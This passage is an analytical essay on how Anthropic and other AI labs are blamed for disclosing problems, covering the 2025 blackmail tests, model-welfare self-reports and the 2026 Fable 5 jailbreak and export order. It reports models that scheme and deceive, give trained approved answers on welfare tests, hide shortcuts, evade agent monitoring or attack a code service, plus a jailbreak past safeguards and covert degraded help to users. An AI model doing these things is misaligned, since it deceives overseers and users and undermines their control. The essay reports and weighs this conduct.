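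The figures are a poor measure of how much harm ChatGPT causes. Mowshowitz (2025), in *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, pointed out that they are far lower than one would expect, given that about 5% of the general population is suicidal at some point in a year. He concluded that OpenAI's tools miss many cases or that most people don't mention their distress to a chatbot. Blaming OpenAI for all 1.2 million would therefore be a good example of the habit Jai described, since the company had mostly just counted people who were already suffering. UnHerd came close to this view when it observed that earlier internet communities, including a 1990s newsgroup for people contemplating suicide, had faced far less scrutiny. However, that newsgroup had a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, and no company was writing the replies.

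The reception was mixed rather than furious, though, and several critics wanted OpenAI to disclose more. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, notes that a day after OpenAI's post, the New York Times ran an opinion piece by Steven Adler, who had led safety research projects at OpenAI. Adler objected that the company had given no earlier figures for comparison, so nobody could tell whether things were improving. OpenAI had published nothing until October, but by then the parents of a teenager who died by suicide after asking ChatGPT for help had already sued it, alleging that it had shortened its safety testing and lowered its guardrails.

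The reaction was milder than in May, even though the subject was grimmer. This may be because OpenAI announced the numbers and a remedy together, and because nobody could mistake the numbers for a feature. If so, labs have some control over how people receive their bad news.

Mowshowitz's own post is some of the best evidence for the promise explanation. He praised OpenAI's effort, then criticised Anthropic at greater length for telling Claude to keep an emotional distance from users. He said he did so because Anthropic was worthy of criticism at that level, and his standards for OpenAI were rather lower. So even a writer who had defended Anthropic in May judged it more strictly, out of respect for the company.

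### Does the blame make labs publish less?

Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, predicted in May that more labs would now hide their results. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could kill everyone and seldom defends a lab, also argued that attacking Anthropic for reporting these faults would teach it to keep quiet, because it had looked for them voluntarily and could stop. He advised people to ask why OpenAI hadn't reported the same thing, and to press lawmakers for independent observers who could test every lab's models with or without the companies' consent. He thought it fair to criticise a company over reports it can't prevent, but warned that even then anger would teach the company to hide a model's misbehaviour, because nobody yet knows how to fix it.

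So far there is little sign of the effect he feared. Bowman deleted his post, but Anthropic published the study of 16 models a month later. OpenAI continued to write about distressed users, and announced in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact. But both companies were already publishing, and nobody outside the other labs knows which tests those labs decided not to run.

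Outside testing is becoming more common, which should reduce the problem. Axios' *Study* (2026) covered research finding that chatbots from several companies were getting better at identifying suicide risk. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all had to respond to the same report, so none of them suffered for being the only company to look for problems. SB 53, a 2025 California law, also requires developers of the most capable models to publish a report with each new model.

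### The critics' reply

Many of Anthropic's critics blame it for building the technology and have no complaint about its tests. Yudkowsky agrees with them. In the same posts where he defended the company for reporting its results, he wrote that it was fine to attack Anthropic for training and promoting a more powerful model and for taking part in an arms race.

Jai's argument is hard to apply to Anthropic because it defends people who leave a situation better than it would have been without them. Anthropic makes and sells the models whose dangers it reports, whereas New York didn't create homelessness in order to study it. Anthropic also advertised Claude Opus 4 as the best coding model in the world. If its success makes rivals hurry, things may be worse than if the company had never existed, and good system cards might not make up for that. The dangers can also serve as advertising. Jan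 Leike, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that his favourite thing about Claude 4 was that it was so strong the company had to turn on extra safeguards.

Critics also say that Anthropic weakens its commitments when they become inconvenient. Nine days before releasing Claude Opus 4, it relaxed the security standard it was about to apply to the model. The standard no longer required protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by employees with access to the systems that process them. Anthropic called the change minor. Mowshowitz disagreed and said that making it so close to the release was dangerously bad form.

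He also agreed with a complaint involving Apollo Research, an outside tester. Apollo had advised against releasing an early version of the model because it schemed and deceived so readily. Anthropic reported this advice and said it had since largely fixed the main cause, but it released the final model without having Apollo's results on that version.

Anthropic has since amended its core safety principle. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, says the company is dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. She argues that its policies always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm current AI can do, such as through ordinary chatbot errors. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* accuses Anthropic of lobbying against regulation and of mostly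 failing to support SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest models.

Anthropic's defenders have answers to some of these criticisms. On regulation, the company told California's governor in 2024 that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, and it endorsed SB 53 a year later. On speeding up AI, they argue that if Anthropic stopped, its rivals would carry on and the industry would lose a lab that pushes the others to be more careful. One of its executives told The Christian Science Monitor that the company wants to put pressure on all the labs. OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models in August 2025, which is some evidence that this works. But the pressure can't be very strong, since xAI released Grok 4 without a system card less than two months after Anthropic published a 120-page one.

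Their answer on commitments is weaker. Mowshowitz says it is vastly better to have written rules and change them openly than to have none, and a lab with no rules can't be caught weakening them. But people rely on such rules when they decide whether to trust a company or regulate it, so a rule that the company weakens just before it would become restrictive may leave them worse informed than no rule at all. Mowshowitz partly concedes this when he says the system only works if the rules bind the company in advance.

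The complaints about blackmail apply about as much to several of Anthropic's rivals, so aiming them at Anthropic alone is unfair. The charge of speeding up AI applies to OpenAI and Google too. The weakened security rule was Anthropic's own decision, and it would have been just as open to criticism if the company had never published any tests.

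## 2026: model welfare and the US order against Claude Fable 5

In April 2026 Mowshowitz wrote a long post about the welfare of Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.7. Before criticising the company himself, he said that Anthropic was the only lab that took model welfare seriously enough to try to do anything about it, so people who care about the subject often get mad at Anthropic.

His main worry was that Anthropic relies heavily on asking its models how they are. Opus 4.7 rated its circumstances at 4.5 out of 7, higher than any earlier model. Anthropic said this was partly because the model gave less weight to its own welfare, and admitted it couldn't tell whether that was healthy calm or a trained habit of setting its interests aside. When testers showed the model a draft of its own system card, it said the draft understated this problem. In 99% of interviews, it said its self-reports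 might mean little because they came from training.

Mowshowitz's best guess was that Opus 4.7 had learned to give the approved answers. He quoted a researcher known as Janus, who imagines a school that starts surveying its pupils' mental health. A child who hates the school could look bored in class before, but now has to smile and work out which answers the school wants. Mowshowitz didn't think Anthropic had deliberately trained for good scores. Chris Olah of Anthropic replied to Janus that he knew of no training likely to make the reports less honest, and that the welfare team planned to investigate.

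Another, more practical complaint was that Anthropic offered the tool that lets a model end a conversation only in chat. Opus 4.7 put 47 percentage points more weight on being able to do so than five other models did on average, and Mowshowitz thought that extending the tool to every product was an obvious step.

I don't think this criticism is the error Jai described. Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic, thinks its welfare work has done more good than harm, and says he is sad that other labs take model welfare so much less seriously. Under asymmetric justice, Anthropic would get no such credit. Anthropic had also already built the tool for ending conversations, so asking it to use the tool more widely seems fair.

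Janus goes further, seeing a strong case that Anthropic's welfare efforts have so far left its models worse off. If so, Anthropic can't use Jai's argument to defend itself. But Janus's claim would be very hard to establish, since much of the evidence about how models feel consists of the same self-reports that Janus distrusts. Newer models haven't made this easier. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz wrote that the model had the best results of any recent one on Anthropic's welfare and alignment tests, but that it looked to him mostly like the best test taker. In 74% of interviews, the model said it might be answering positively only because of its training.

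Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argues in *A warning about 'model welfare'* that the evidence doesn't justify giving models any rights, and that doing so would make AI harder to contain and align. Willison (2026), a software developer, quoted the piece on his blog in September 2026. In October Anthropic announced a ban on sustained and needless cruelty to its models, which applies only in extreme cases. Suleyman later called protecting model welfare very dangerous, because he thinks models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control.

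Suleyman runs a competitor's AI business, so he isn't a neutral judge. But he objects to Anthropic's help because he thinks it is harmful, not because he thinks it is too little, and someone who fully agreed with Jai's essay could object for the same reason. Still, a lab that ignored model welfare would have avoided both sets of critics. That fits Jai's description, but it would also be true if people simply argue about whatever a lab does or publishes.

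### How Fable 5 disappeared and came back

Also in April 2026, Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model and warned that it was too dangerous to release to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their systems.

The US government had shown little patience with such warnings. In 2025 Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. But after Mythos, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, officials began discussing a government review of new models before release. The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from roughly 50 companies to 120.

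On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. It gave Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards so broad that many users complained about them. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and that the government hadn't objected.

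The first row was about a policy Anthropic had mentioned in the system card. The model would detect requests related to developing frontier AI models and give less effective help without telling the user. Willison described a huge outcry, and by 11 June the company had apologised and promised to make the restriction visible. As with the blackmail tests of 2025, people knew about the policy only because Anthropic had disclosed it. This time, though, they were angry about something the company had chosen to do to its customers, and they got it to change the policy.

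That evening Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told administration officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. Herrera and Nolan (2026) write that this happened almost by accident, while Amazon was stress-testing the model. But it may have been less accidental, because *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning.

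On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export control order from the Commerce Department. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

The government let a group of American organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. By then, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter that, in over 99% of cases, stopped the technique Amazon had reported, but the filter also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and faster warnings about serious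 jailbreaks. Fortune (2026) reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

### Why the government acted

David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, gave the administration's account on X the day after the order. According to Tom's Hardware's summary, he said a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, and the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused, so the administration reluctantly imposed the controls, which it wanted to lift once the company had fixed the problem. An unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and would have avoided the order if it had paused access.

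A source at Anthropic described the day differently, saying that the government called at one o'clock, gave the company 90 minutes to take down the models because of a national security threat, and offered no further details. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the order also gave no specifics. The company believed the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws that other companies' models could find too.

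In both accounts, officials wanted the model offline and Anthropic argued instead of complying. The accounts differ on how much warning and explanation Anthropic received. The outcome partly supports Sacks, because the government lifted the controls after Anthropic blocked the technique. But the company also had to negotiate for more than two weeks and agreed to a list of wider commitments.

Many people suspected that an earlier dispute was behind the order. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", citing concerns about autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The administration responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. Sacks denied that the dispute had any connection with the export order. Reece (2026), a blogger who quoted Sacks's post, thought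 the mistrust must have had some influence, and The Decoder cited a source who thought the government's relationship with Anthropic may have mattered more than the security risk. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration, said he couldn't tell whether it was targeting Anthropic or taking an extreme position on national security.

Some of Anthropic's supporters suggested the government was punishing the company for raising the alarm about Mythos. The dates don't fit this well, because the warnings came in April, and in June the government apparently let the launch go ahead, then acted within a day of hearing from Amazon. Officials also had their own reasons to worry, since the National Security Agency was already using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products. The warnings probably did make officials quicker to believe a jailbreak of this model was an emergency. An official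 said the government didn't regard other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

Mowshowitz thought the most likely explanation for the order was that officials panicked and didn't understand how jailbreaks work. He also thought hostility to Anthropic might have played a part, but said no outsider could know how much. He didn't say the warnings caused the order.

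### Whether Anthropic asked for it

Mowshowitz was angrier with the onlookers who said Anthropic deserved it. Some said a company that calls its models dangerous can't complain when the government believes it. Others thought Anthropic should have kept quiet about the danger, or that its warnings were only marketing. He found it crazy that people thought the government was responding to Anthropic's statements about the danger rather than to the danger itself, and that they approved of punishing the company for those statements.

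This is closer to Jai's pattern than anything in the 2025 backlash. On this view, a rival with an equally dangerous model would deserve better treatment if it had said nothing. That gets the blame the wrong way round, unless Anthropic was exaggerating. The digital rights group EFF thinks it was, at least in part. It says Anthropic fed public anxiety about Mythos, and that the model may be only a modest improvement on existing technology. But EFF doesn't conclude that Anthropic deserved the order. It opposes the export controls and says regulators should be cutting through the hype.

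*Did Anthropic Ask For This?* (Gyges, 2026) gives the most careful version of "they asked for it", based on what Anthropic had said about regulation. Days before the order, Amodei had published an essay proposing that governments be able to block a model if a third-party assessment found unacceptable risks. He limited this power to four kinds of risk, including cybersecurity, and wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Gyges goes through the proposal phrase by phrase and finds that the government followed it. In this reading, Amazon was the third party, the risk was to cybersecurity, and Anthropic's right to sue was the protection against arbitrary decisions.

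The last step is weak, because Anthropic said it wanted a process set out in law that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts, and an order that doesn't specify the problem fits that description poorly. Mowshowitz compared the argument to telling someone who complained that the house was cold that they can't object when somebody burns it down.

Gyges's criticism of Anthropic's judgement is stronger. The company kept asking for more government power over AI, even after a much less predictable administration took office. Gyges suspects Anthropic mostly imagined such rules applying to other people. If that is right, the company was careless about who would use the power, and people could fairly criticise it for that while still thinking the order was wrong. Gyges admits to a good amount of schadenfreude, and thinks the order was probably at least somewhat political or arbitrary.

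Sacks made a related charge, that Anthropic's reaction was "very much at odds with their branding" as a safety company. People had judged Anthropic's promises by the same standard in 2025. Even Mowshowitz accepted part of the charge. He thought Anthropic should have taken the model down when the government asked, however foolish the request seemed, and kept arguing afterwards.

### Had the safeguards failed?

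Some people who disliked the order also made a technical case against Anthropic. The company had released a very capable model to the public on the understanding that its safeguards would block risky cybersecurity work, and Amazon got past them. Arguing that weaker models could have produced the same answers doesn't help much, because the same method might also have worked on a request that only Fable could fulfil. Anthropic had said at the launch that people would probably find some jailbreaks, but warning about such failures doesn't make them acceptable.

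Anthropic answered that it had deliberately set its filters to block a lot of work that was almost certainly harmless. A minor jailbreak could unlock some of this work without unlocking anything dangerous, and the company said that Amazon's jailbreak had done only that. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could reproduce the most worrying item in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained.

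These tests are good evidence that what Amazon obtained was harmless, but weaker evidence about what else its method could have unlocked. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Mowshowitz proposed an experiment to settle this. Testers would take software with an unpatched flaw that Mythos could exploit but weaker models couldn't, and see whether someone using the jailbreak on Fable did better than people using the weaker models. Better results with Fable would mean the safeguards had failed in a way that mattered.

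Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with an emergency so serious that the government had to cut off every foreign user within hours. But it doesn't excuse Anthropic for refusing a temporary pause, because neither side could have been sure that Friday how serious the danger was.

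### Whether labs will test and report less

Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage labs from being open with the government about future models, Nolan reported. Others feared, as some had in 2025, that labs would stop looking for problems. Murphy made his prediction within two days of the order, and events in the months since have only partly tested it.

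Anthropic itself didn't retreat when Fable 5 returned. It invited outside researchers to submit jailbreaks and said it was drafting a common scale for their severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale might prevent another dispute like the one in June, when Anthropic and the government couldn't agree on whether there was an emergency. But Anthropic made these promises while it badly needed the government's goodwill, so they aren't evidence of what a lab would volunteer without pressure.

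Other labs have also kept disclosing faults. In October 2026 Google reported a training mistake that had led one of its models to hide more of the shortcuts it took, and used it to explain why it doesn't normally train models that way. The same month METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publicly reported gaps in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. OpenAI had given outside researchers deep access for three weeks, and it has since extended the monitoring. Both companies could have kept these problems private, and the Fable order evidently didn't stop them from publishing or letting outsiders look.

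An attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a service for sharing code, came to light only later, which is less encouraging. But companies have ordinary reasons to keep quiet about such an incident, such as embarrassment and the risk of a lawsuit, so the silence is poor evidence that anyone learned from Anthropic's experience to hide things.

The order may have more effect on what labs say about their models' capabilities. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government before release. A lab with a model near that level now has a reason to test the model's hacking ability less thoroughly, or to describe the results modestly. It could also keep a model below that level. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic did something like this with Claude Opus 5, by training it mainly to carry out tasks for other models and avoiding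 the long-range planning that he thinks makes Mythos so good at hacking. He doesn't connect this to the order.
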